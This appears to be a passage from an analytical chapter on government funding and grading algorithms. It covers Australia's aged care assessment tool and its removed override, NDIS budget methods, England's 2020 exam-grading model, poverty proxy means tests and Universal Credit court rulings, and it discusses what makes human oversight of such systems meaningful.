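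A delegate can prevent a serious input error by noticing, for example, that an assessor has recorded a man as walking unaided when the notes mention a walking frame. But this only checks the form's accuracy, and the delegate has no way to deal with an accurate form that produces a poor result. Officials could not tell the committee how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

Assessors can use the form's free-text boxes to describe whatever the fixed questions miss. Atkinson confirmed that the algorithm does not use this text. Officials defended the boxes as valuable for the support plan, which sets out what help the person needs and how to arrange it. The assessor writes the plan after the algorithm has produced the level.

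Suppose Mavis lives up a steep flight of steps and the form has no question about them. The assessor can describe them in a free-text box, and the plan might then put more of her budget into help with shopping. But the budget stays the same size, so she will get less help with something else. Pocock objected that the text could hardly be very important if it didn't affect a person's level or priority. Officials answered that an assessment is about more than those two things, which is true, but the level limits how much of the plan the person can afford.

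### The case for taking the override away

Greg Pugh, a more senior official in the department, told the same hearing that the old system was not working. Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs often got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages were approved at level four, the highest in the old scheme, but in some jurisdictions up to 60 per cent were. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds that had built up in the old scheme.

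The regional figures are the stronger evidence. If two people with the same needs get different budgets because they live in different states, the system is unfair to one of them, and neither is likely to find out. A single formula removes that kind of difference at the last step. But regions also differ in age, illness and the family help available, so some of the gap may have been justified. To find out how much, the department would have to compare people with similar needs in different places.

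The $4 billion is harder to interpret because the total doesn't show why the money went unspent. Some people may have had larger budgets than they needed, but money also goes unspent when local providers have no staff available or when someone saves for a bad month.

Assessors still influence the result through the information they enter. Pugh told the committee that the tool is only as strong as that information. Two assessors may record the same hesitant answer differently, so people with identical needs may get different results even though the algorithm treats identical forms identically. A formula can also be consistent while giving everyone too little. Pugh's figures bear mainly on fairness between applicants rather than on whether each one receives enough.

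The department has said that aged care funding is limited and that standard assessments distribute it consistently, EconoTimes reported. If assessors could raise someone's level without having to find the money, the government would have less control over its spending. That concern is legitimate, but it supports limiting or auditing overrides as much as banning them.

Sam Rae, the minister responsible for aged care, has said the new system is faster, fairer and more equitable. He points out that qualified assessors carry out the wider process, and that they completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026. That number is evidence of speed, but it does not measure how many people ended up at the right level.

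### What the trials tested

Accounts differ on whether the tool was trialled before its launch. The federal MP David Batt writes in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* that the government introduced it without a trial, while the department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023. Both have a point, because there were several versions of the tool.

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the tool's result. The trial could show whether assessors found the form workable, but not whether the funding levels were right, because the actors had no real care needs.

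The national live trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments of real people over three months, mainly to gather data for designing the classification system. The department later cited these assessments in a prepared answer about how anyone could know the algorithm would give the correct result, saying the algorithm was built on them. Data used to build a formula are poor evidence that it works, because the designers have already adjusted the formula to fit them. A proper test needs new cases and an independent judgement of what each person requires.

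The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the 2023 data. The consultants examined whether the data were complete and reliable enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. They did not review the modelling, and they said their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They thought it prudent to run a new classification system for a time without letting it affect anyone's funding. They urged the department not to rely on their opinions alone and to validate the data further.

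The consultants also found that the two incontinence scales and the depression scale were each completed by fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or fewer than about 660 people. They thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for those tools. If so, the gaps were not a mistake, but they still left less information about people with incontinence or depression.

Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, and the department had to remind them of the tests' importance. One of these tests was the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment. The department later recommended culturally specific tools like this one to assessors in place of an override for First Nations people.

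When the consultants wrote, they understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would help determine how much responsibility a human kept. They expected the model to start placing people in the existing programmes on 1 July 2024. According to the officials, the government chose to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which took effect that same day, so it decided before the model could have any record in ordinary service.

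The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman responded that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Neither trial tested the system that began in November 2025, which combined eight funding levels, the new Act and no override for ongoing home support.

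### What the review figures can and cannot measure

An older person who disagrees with a level can ask the department for an internal review. At the March 2026 hearing, Pugh reported around 800 requests since 1 November 2025 about decisions by assessment organisations. The department had finalised 181 of them and reached a different decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

Batt reports 989 requests for review in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, an increase from about 14 a month to almost 200. A new programme, new charges and heavy publicity could explain part of the increase. Under the old system, an assessor could also deal with some disagreements before they became requests for review.

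By early June, according to Liao, the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request found to have no legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The department changed 22 per cent of all the decisions it finalised, but 59 per cent of the 224 that it either affirmed or changed. The second figure better shows what happened once a reviewer reached a conclusion. It is a less useful guide to the next applicant's chances, because the people who withdrew may have had weaker cases or been too tired or ill to continue. The 65 missing requests could also change either percentage.

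These figures do not measure how often the formula gives the wrong level. In the department's view, the law permits only the level that the criteria produce, so a reviewer who accepts the answers cannot give a different level. Many of the 132 changes probably came from wrong or incomplete answers. A person whose answers were accurate but whose level was inadequate might be among the 92 whose decisions the department affirmed, or might never have applied for a review.

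The small number of requests is not reassuring either. Rae puts the number of assessments at 250,000 in half a year, so 989 requests in five months is roughly one for every 200 assessments. Some of the people who did not request a review were surely satisfied, but others may not have known they could request one, may have missed the 28-day limit, or may have seen no point in challenging a formula.

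### The changes of June 2026

Pressure on the government grew in the first half of 2026. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, the unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. In June, SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported that the government had quietly begun a rapid review of the algorithm.

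On 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, speak and swallow within a few years. Liao reports that the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent such cases were. A person may still manage fairly well on the day of the assessment and be unable to stand a few months later. If every answer on the day was true, the fault is a specification error, because the rule gives too little weight to how fast someone is getting worse. The new pathway addresses this error only for motor neurone disease and doesn't help people with other illnesses that progress just as quickly.

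Another change took effect on 29 June. Until then, the system locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it, even if someone later noticed an error, though a delegate could ask the department for a correction within 42 days of the decision. According to training materials described in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, delegates can now return an assessment for amendment before making a final decision and can see both the original and revised results. The government also promised an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the level does not seem to match the person's needs, but there too assessors can change only the algorithm's inputs.

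Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called the editing function a potential workaround and "not really a fix". It does fix one problem, because it allows known mistakes in locked forms to be corrected. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people in disputes about their care, called the escalation pathway sensible but asked for independent advocates to take part and for clearer routes of appeal.

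The editing function also creates a risk of inaccurate answers. A delegate who believes a level is too low can now send the form back, ask the assessor to look at the answers again, and see whether the level goes up. This is how the process should work when the first answers were wrong, but when they were right, the assessor can help the person only by recording something less accurate. There is no evidence that assessors do this, but the rule gives a sympathetic assessor a motive. An open override would at least leave an honest record of the assessor's disagreement with the formula, which the department could learn from.

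### The inquiries and what they left untested

In October 2025, before the scheme started, the Senate committee report *Aged care service delivery* (Parliament of Australia) urged the Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent watchdog, to consider an urgent review of the assessment system. By July 2026 the Inspector-General was openly critical. The Inspector-General's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the assessment tool among several features that may undermine the programme's aim of helping people stay at home. The list also includes long waits, higher prices and the structure of co-payments, so the algorithm is only one possible reason a person cannot get enough help.

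The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it and called for human oversight and accessible review. Critics were less satisfied with its scope. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the system, not the algorithm itself.

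The Ombudsman concluded in a report published on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the public could not tell from the available information how answers led to results, and that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. The first was to explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a way to seek review, and publish the business rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

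The report described the tool as a "technological black box" in the absence of more transparency. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box model. Both descriptions can be true, because regression equations are simple enough for an outside statistician to check, but only if the statistician has them. The official noted that the department treated its algorithm for residential care funding in the same way, which is consistent but does not help anyone check a home care level.

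On 6 October 2026, eleven months after the scheme began, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. An outside team could test this by recalculating the levels for a few hundred completed forms with the names removed. If the results matched, people could check for malfunctions without relying on the department, but would still not know whether the levels were adequate.

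The Ombudsman's findings concern how the department ran the system and what the law allows officials to do. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. The report therefore does not prove that the algorithm usually underestimates need or that its mistakes are rare.

In November 2026 a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee found that flawed scoring causes severe delays in care and pushes people into hospital or residential care too early. The second claim is consistent with the remaining override rules, which let an assessor recommend a nursing home but not a higher level of help at home. The delays also have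 other causes, since about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the new rule took effect, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

### The override bill and the plans for 2027

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill in 2026 to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the department had used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm had set their level wrongly would have a right to reassessment.

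According to the petition about the person with a brain tumour, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. A campaign page is a weak source for parliamentary business, but the bill probably has not become law, since the Ombudsman was still recommending an override later, in October, and the Senate committee was still asking for one in November.

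The Ombudsman's proposal differs a little from Ruston's. It would give the power to delegates, who could substitute a decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The best-interests test is broader. A delegate could take into account that a level was clinically reasonable for a man's condition but left him unable to stay near his wife. This test would also cost more, because almost everyone would be better off with a larger budget. The department noted the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation process.

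The government has offered a new review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Its value will depend on what counts as exceptional and on whether the reviewer can set a different level or only ask for better answers. If the reviewer can set a different level, some people whose forms are accurate will have a remedy for the first time. The review would still come after the decision, so a frail person would have to notice the problem and seek a review.

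The government has also announced an independent review of both the classification and the priority algorithms, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027. Yesil Science makes the fair point that giving assessors an override does not repair the formula. An override helps only those whose assessor recognises the problem and is willing to act on it, while everyone else keeps the level the formula gives them.

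## What appeals and courts can correct

An older Australian who asks for a review of a home care level can get a wrong answer corrected, but can't get a level that the formula would never produce. How much an appeal can achieve depends on what the reviewer may examine and order. A reviewer might be allowed to read every doctor's letter and check every calculation, but have no power to change the amount of money.

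A tribunal that finds a decision wrong can usually either replace it with its own or send the case back to the agency to decide again (called remitting). If it remits the case, the person has to wait longer and may get the same result.

### A fixed method for disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 750,000 Australians with disabilities. Staff at the agency that runs it use computer tools to draft a person's plan, and can then amend the draft. In 2024 Parliament legislated for a different approach, called new framework planning, in which an assessor interviews the person using a standard tool and a fixed method turns the assessment into a budget.

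Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported on an internal briefing that November, where a director told agency staff that the budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate, the official who approves the plan, could accept the assessment behind the budget or request a new one, but could not change the budget itself. A manager also passed on legal advice that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which conducts merits reviews of federal decisions, could order the agency to redo an assessment it thought was wrong, but could not amend the plan.

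Senators questioned the agency about this the same week. According to CathNews's summary of a Guardian report, deputy chief executive Matthew Swainson eventually confirmed that participants would no longer be able to appeal to the tribunal against their total funding. *‘Nightmare scenario for disabled people’* (Lyons, 2025) also reported the agency's public reply that people would keep their right to a tribunal review and that the process was not automated, because an assessor would talk with each person. The interview is not automated, but that does not answer a complaint about the calculation that follows.

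In the year to June 2025, people using the existing appeal brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal, and the agency's decision changed in 73 per cent of them, according to Lyons. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 73 per cent of all plans were wrong. The high rate may be a sign that the tribunal was correcting many poor decisions, but also that staff were making inconsistent ones, which is the government's reason for wanting a fixed method.

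### What the tribunal may do under the Act

The tribunal can do more than send a plan back. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (2025), as it stood in November 2025, the tribunal has all the powers the agency's chief executive had in making the original decision. If it is satisfied that the person needs a new assessment, it must arrange one. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) likewise describes the tribunal as standing in the shoes of the original decision maker.

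But under section 32K, the budget "must be worked out" by applying the assessment report using a method in the scheme's rules. The chief executive has no power to choose another figure, so the tribunal has none either. On this reading, the tribunal's powers depend on the type of error.

| What went wrong | What the tribunal can do |
|---|---|
| The assessment missed or misrecorded a need | Arrange a replacement for all or part of it |
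| The agency misapplied the budget method | Apply the method correctly |
| The agency made a poor choice about funding periods or who manages the money | Make a different choice within the rules |
| The assessment is accurate and the agency applied the method correctly, but the budget is too small | Nothing that would raise the budget |

Suppose an assessor correctly records that a man needs help to eat, and the method allots him six hours of help a week when he needs ten. The tribunal can confirm that the record is accurate and that the method produces six hours, but it cannot award him ten. The managers at the briefing were therefore right about the consequence for him, although they attributed it to the tribunal's powers rather than to the method.

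A replacement assessment also carries a risk, because the department's fact sheet warns that it may lower the person's assessed needs, and the person cannot keep the old assessment if it was better. Under the current system, 69 per cent of reassessed plans rose and 31 per cent fell in the three months to September 2025, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS participant experience* (2026). Those reassessments were not all appeals, and staff could still amend the plans, so the results may be quite different under a fixed method.

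The Act may offer one way to challenge the method itself. It requires the minister to be satisfied that the rules take adequate account of the variety of factors affecting people's needs. A participant might ask a court whether the minister could reasonably have been satisfied of that. The court would be reviewing the legality of the rules, and a win could help everyone whose budget depended on them, but few people could afford to bring such a case.

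### The delay and the amendments of 2026

No one has yet received a budget under the new method. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules public consultation on new framework planning* reports that the government postponed the start from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027 after hearing from people with disabilities, their families and advocates. Adults will move to the new method in stages until December 2030.

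Parliament also passed a bill amending the Act on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the method may now set an amount below the actual cost of a support. It may also cap the funding for a type of support, such as home modifications. The tribunal cannot raise someone's funding above that cap, even if they prove that the ramp they need costs more.

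Another amendment lets the chief executive replace an action taken by a computer program if the action is not "correct or preferable", the usual test in Australian merits review. This power applies only where the Act or the minister has authorised a program to act in the chief executive's place. The Act's list omits sections 32K and 32L, which govern budgets and assessments, because the government had not settled how planning would work. The minister can add them later. Even then, the chief executive would presumably have to follow the budget method, since the replacement must also be something the Act allows.

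Much will depend on rules the government was still writing in August 2026. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper, asked the public when the agency should arrange a replacement assessment. It said details of the budget calculations would follow later in the year, after more testing, but that the method would vary by type of support. Complex home modifications would need quotes, daily help would depend on an estimate of hours, and behaviour support would have set funding levels.

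Appeals will probably achieve more where the budget is based on a quote, because a quote is evidence about one person's house. Where budgets are set by level, the person can dispute only which level they belong in. An independent review of the amendments must examine how they affect appeal rights, but it is due to start in October 2027, only six months after the new plans begin.

### School grades in England in 2020

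England tried a narrow appeal system in 2020, and it lasted four days after the first results came out. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked each school to submit a grade for every pupil in every subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. It then used a statistical model to bring the grades into line with previous years. For all but small groups of pupils, the model set the teachers' grades aside and kept only their ranking. It worked out how many of each grade the school should get, roughly as follows:

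share of a grade = school's past share + r × (share expected for this year's pupils − share expected for past pupils)

The expected shares came from pupils' results in earlier exams, and r was the proportion of this year's pupils with such results on record. Exam boards then assigned the grades in rank order.

At a school where nobody had recently got an A* in history, the formula might put the expected share of A* grades at 1 per cent if this year's 25 pupils had slightly better earlier results than their predecessors. That is a quarter of one pupil, so the best historian in the class would probably get an A at most, whatever she might have written in the exam. This could happen even if her school ranked her correctly and the exam board made no mistake.

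Ofqual set out the grounds of appeal in May 2020, in its decisions following the consultation *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*. A school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong information, or if the exam board had used the wrong data or made a mistake allocating or communicating grades. It could not appeal against the model. A pupil could not challenge the teachers' grade or ranking, and had to rely on the school to bring any appeal. These grounds covered input errors and malfunctions but not the historian's complaint.

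Ofqual had reasons for limiting appeals. Pupils had sat no exam, so an appeal panel would have had no script to re-mark. Schools could see only their own pupils, and raising one school's grades because its teachers were confident would have been unfair to schools with more cautious teachers.

Shortly before results day, Ofqual widened the grounds for appeal. Schools could now argue that their past results were a poor guide to that year's pupils, for example because a single-sex school had begun admitting both sexes or a fire had disrupted an earlier year. This allowed schools to challenge a fault in how the model treated a whole school, but it was less obviously useful to one outstanding pupil in an otherwise ordinary year.

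A-level results came out on 13 August, and about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the ones schools had submitted. The government had promised that pupils could use mock exam results in an appeal. Ofqual published criteria for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, after protests by pupils and pressure from members of Parliament, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model's results. Pupils received the grade their school had submitted, or the model's grade if that was higher. By then, campaigners had been preparing legal challenges, but no court had ruled on the model, and appeals could not yet have changed many grades.

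The reversal raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and left universities with more qualified applicants than they had planned for. Giving everyone the teachers' grades helped pupils whom the model had graded too low, but it also rewarded schools that had graded generously.

### Formulas that estimate poverty

Public outrage could overturn school grades within days because pupils knew what grades their teachers had expected. But a family that fails a poverty test in rural Bangladesh may have nothing to compare the result with.

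Many governments in poorer countries want to give cash to the poorest households but cannot check incomes, because few people have payslips or file tax returns. They often use a proxy means test, which estimates how well off a household is from traits that an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the roof, the number of children and whether anyone owns a motorbike. Statisticians begin with a survey that measured what households actually consumed, and estimate weights for each trait:

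log of consumption = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + e

Each x is a trait and each b is its weight. The last term, e, is the part of a household's consumption that its traits do not explain. For a new applicant the government knows the traits but not e, so it leaves e out and compares the rest with a cut-off.

Two families each have a tin roof, three children and a motorbike. The father in the first family has steady work, while the father in the second has been ill since the spring and his family has been borrowing to buy food. If the form does not ask about recent illness, both families get the same score, and both may miss the cut-off. The second family could appeal if the interviewer had wrongly recorded a tiled roof. If the record is accurate, they have nothing to correct, because the illness that made them poor is in e, the error term, which is not part of the score.

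The errors can be very large. *Targeting the Poorest* (2011), a study by Stephen Kidd and Emily Wylde for the Australian aid agency, tested the method on survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. The formula missed between 44 and 55 per cent of the intended recipients when a programme was meant to cover the poorest 20 per cent of people, and between 57 and 71 per cent when it was meant to cover the poorest 10 per cent.

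In a district of 1,000 households with 200 intended recipients, the first range would mean that between 88 and 110 of those recipients got nothing. Because the programme still has 200 places, the same number of better-off households would get the money instead. These errors come from the design of the formula. In real programmes, more errors arise when interviewers miss houses, record traits wrongly or work from an old list. An appeal limited to the household's data can reduce these additional errors, which is worth doing, but even a perfect one would leave about half of the poorest fifth without help.

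Using data from nine African countries, Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle found in *A Poor Means Test?* (2018) that proxy means tests keep out many people who are not poor, but that the standard test also excludes many who are. Even with a budget large enough to end poverty if the government knew exactly who was poor, none of the targeting methods they simulated brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its starting value. Some variants of the formula did better than the standard one, so a better formula can help people who would not benefit from appealing against errors in their data.

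### Universal Credit and the limits of legality review

Courts can sometimes correct a bad rule, but two English judgments about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, show how limited this power is. The benefit tops up claimants' wages. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period that starts on the same date each time, and a computer reduces the benefit by part of the earnings the claimant received in that period. Employers report pay to the tax authority, so the calculation can usually be done without an official.

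Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers had monthly salaries and assessment periods that began around their payday. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid them a day or more early. Two salaries could then be counted in one assessment period and none in the next, so their benefit swung even though their work and wages had not changed.

They also lost money overall. Parents may earn a certain amount in each period, called the work allowance, before the benefit starts to fall. Suppose the allowance is £300, a mother earns £1,000 a month, and each pound above the allowance reduces her benefit by 63 pence, the rate at the time. With one salary in each of two periods, the total reduction is

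2 × 0.63 × (1,000 − 300) = £882.

With both salaries in the first period and none in the second, it is

0.63 × (2,000 − 300) = £1,071.

She loses £189 because she cannot carry the second period's allowance over. (The sum assumes that her benefit is large enough to absorb the whole reduction.)

The High Court decided in the women's favour in 2019 by reading the regulations differently from the government. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected that reading and held that the regulations did require the computer to count pay in the period when it arrived. The program was therefore following its specification, but the court still found for the women because the minister had acted irrationally in making no exception for people in their position.

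English judges can strike down a rule as irrational only if no reasonable minister could have adopted it. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, concluded that the women had met this test. The swings in their income were arbitrary and made it hard to budget. They also undermined the benefit's own aims of rewarding work and resembling a monthly wage. The government argued that any system needs clear rules and that changing an automated one would be expensive. But the problem affected a definable group whose paydays clashed with their assessment dates, and the government could fix it without redesigning the benefit. That November it amended the regulations so that officials could move a salary payment into a different period.

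Sharon Pantellerisco's problem also came from the calendar. She worked 16 hours a week at the national living wage, but her employer paid her every four weeks. The government caps the total benefits a household can receive, and exempts people who earn enough in an assessment period. The threshold was 16 hours' pay a week, converted to a monthly figure:

16 × 52 ÷ 12 = 69.3 hours' pay.

She was paid for 64 hours of work every four weeks, so she fell short in every period with one payday, normally 11 out of 12. In the other period, she received two payments and easily passed. A colleague with the same hours and hourly wage who was paid monthly would have been exempt all year.

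The High Court found this irrational too, a month after *Johnson*. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Pantellerisco* (2021). Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, gave the leading judgment. The difficulty arose from basic features of the benefit, which measures income by the calendar month and sets the exemption by earnings rather than hours. Helping people on a four-week pay cycle would have meant deciding how to convert different patterns of pay into monthly amounts, which would have affected the rest of the system. The court thought the government should make those choices, and that a rule could be lawful even if it was harsh on some people.

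The distinction is defensible but uncomfortable. To the claimants, Pantellerisco's treatment made as little sense as Johnson's, and it affected Pantellerisco in most months of the year. The court decided her case differently largely because a remedy would have intruded further on the system's design. A small flaw at the edge of a system may therefore be easier to challenge than a serious one at its centre. That makes sense as a limit on judges, who cannot easily cost a new benefit system, but it does not show that the claimant's result was right.

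*Johnson* also shows that legality review can help more people than an individual appeal. A merits reviewer who found a way to help Danielle Johnson would have settled only her claim, whereas the Court of Appeal's judgment led to a new rule for everyone with the same problem. But 22 months passed between the High Court's decision and the amended regulations, and the women needed lawyers willing to take on a government department.

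### Protecting budgets and equal treatment

Governments have serious reasons for keeping appeals narrow. One, as in aged care, is to control spending. The NDIS costs more than $50 billion a year, and the Parliament of Australia records that the federal and state governments agreed to reduce its annual growth to 5 or 6 per cent or lower. Another is fairness, because a decision that seems generous to one person may be unfair to a neighbour with the same needs who did not appeal.

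That last worry is realistic, because some people are better able to appeal than others. About 18 per cent of people who lodge NDIS appeals have a lawyer, according to National Legal Aid's *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme*. If lawyers help people win bigger budgets, those who can find one may benefit most from a wide right of appeal. A fixed method at least gives two people with the same assessment the same budget, however well they argue.

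But people with the same assessment may not have the same needs. The poverty formula treated the family with the sick father and the family with the steady wage the same, though only one of them was going hungry. Equal treatment is a good argument for a formula that records the differences that matter, but a weaker one for refusing to consider a difference the formula missed. Narrow appeals also still favor people with lawyers, because finding a mistake in an assessment or a misapplied rule also takes expertise.

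CathNews reported that the agency's own modelling showed the new planning system would save money. Some of the saving may come from cutting budgets that were larger than people needed, and some from giving people too little. If people who are given too little cannot win an appeal, the number of successful appeals will not show how much of the saving comes from underfunding them.

The reply is stronger where the total really is fixed, as with the city's housing places, because one family's successful appeal may displace another family. The same was partly true of university places in 2020. A government could still leave room for appeals by holding back some money or places, but it would then have less to distribute at the start.

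### When sending a case back is a remedy

Remitting a case can be a full remedy. A woman asked the NDIS to fund a specially trained sex therapist, and the agency refused. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on the agency's appeal, the tribunal then responsible set the refusal aside and sent the case back with a direction that the support, at the level she had claimed, was reasonable and necessary. The agency still had to reconsider the request, but the direction had settled the question in dispute, so she gained almost as much as she would have from a substituted decision.

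Under a fixed method, a tribunal could not give such a direction about the amount. What a second assessment can achieve then depends on where the first one went wrong. The result of any assessment has roughly three parts:

assessed need = true need + recording error + formula error

Recording error comes from the interview, for example when the person is having an unusually good day or the assessor misunderstands an answer. A new assessment has a fair chance of removing the error, particularly with a different assessor and better evidence. Someone whose first result was much too low because of recording error will probably get a higher one the second time.

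Repeating an assessment does not correct formula error. If the method gives six hours to everyone whose answers match those of the man who needs ten, every accurate reassessment will give him six. He might get more if an assessor made a mistake in his favour, but an appeal should not depend on that. A tribunal with the power to substitute its own decision would not help him either if it had to use the same method. He needs someone with the power to depart from the method, or a change to the method itself.

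Even a useful order can come too late. In another NDIS case, the Federal Court of Australia found no error of law in the tribunal's decision directing the agency to fund a support involving electricity. But the agency had not carried out the directions by 3 October 2024, when the law changed, and the parties then disputed whether it still could.

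## When human involvement counts as meaningful

An appeal usually comes after the harm, so many laws also try to involve a person in the decision. That person's role varies widely. The Australian delegate who must accept the algorithm's home care level and the judge who may ignore a risk score would both satisfy a law that required only human involvement.

Regulators and lawmakers have begun to ask for "meaningful" human involvement, often without defining the term. A workable definition is participation by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to change the result, and who will not be penalized for doing so.

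### Five conditions

Authority is the power to replace the system's result. Information covers the facts about the person, and enough about the system to see where it might go wrong. Competence is the ability to judge what those facts mean, and time means having long enough to do so. Freedom from penalty means that officials do not face a reprimand, a poor appraisal or a lot of extra paperwork for disagreeing with the system.

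Each condition can fail on its own. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), an analysis by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples. It focuses on why oversight fails in practice and offers no legal interpretation. In the Australian Robodebt scheme, staff could in theory stop a false debt notice, but their managers' targets rewarded a high number of notices. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country had a risk score for violent partners but often had too little training to interpret it. The advisory group that Ofqual set up for the 2020 school grades had no power to alter the model.

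A rough calculation shows how the conditions combine. Suppose an official has enough information in 80 per cent of the cases where the result is wrong, and the same is true of competence, time and freedom from penalty. If the four are independent, then

chance of correction = authority × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8

where authority is 1 if she may change the result and 0 if she may not. With authority, she corrects about 41 per cent of the wrong results. Without it, she corrects none. The conditions are not really independent, since an official who is short of time also gathers less information, but the zero does not depend on that assumption.

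The delegate in Mavis's case could be an experienced geriatric nurse with plenty of time, the full assessment notes, the regression equations and a manager who welcomes disagreement. She could work out that the equations count Mavis's falls and poor eyesight separately and miss the extra danger of having both. She would easily meet four of the five conditions, but Mavis would still get the level that the formula gave. The department could double the delegate's training and halve her caseload, and truthfully report both as improvements in human oversight, without increasing Mavis's budget.

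In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the phrase "human in the loop". Being in the loop can mean being kept informed, normally without having to act, as when friends keep someone in the loop. It can also mean receiving information and sending back instructions, as an operator does in a control loop with a remote robot. The delegate is in the loop only in the first sense.

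### What 41 policies ask for

Green's article on human oversight surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms. These documents take three approaches.

| Approach | Policies | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Limits or safeguards where no human takes part |
| Emphasising human discretion | 14 | A human who decides and may depart from the algorithm |
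| Requiring "meaningful" involvement | 7 | A human contribution that is more than a formality |

The first approach is the easiest to get around. An agency can add an official who clicks "approve" and argue that the decision is no longer solely automated. Twelve of these policies also give people a right to human intervention afterwards, but this helps only people who know about the right and ask for it.

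The second approach could help someone whose result was correct, because an official with discretion may depart from it for a good reason. Ten of the 14 documents concern American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. These ten include two rulings in which the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores at sentencing because judges kept their discretion.

None of the seven policies in the third group defines "meaningful". Green finds three recurring elements in them: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. These elements roughly cover authority, information and competence, but they leave out time and freedom from penalty, the two conditions most likely to fail in a busy office.

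Green doubts that even well-placed officials override algorithms wisely. That is a reason to hesitate before giving them authority, but whether they have it is a separate question. Green found the policy documents by searching rather than by random sampling, so the survey shows the range of wording in these policies better than it shows how common each approach is.

### Article 22 and the credit score

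The best-known law of the first kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A public service will usually rely on the last exception.

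In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much it matters that a human makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

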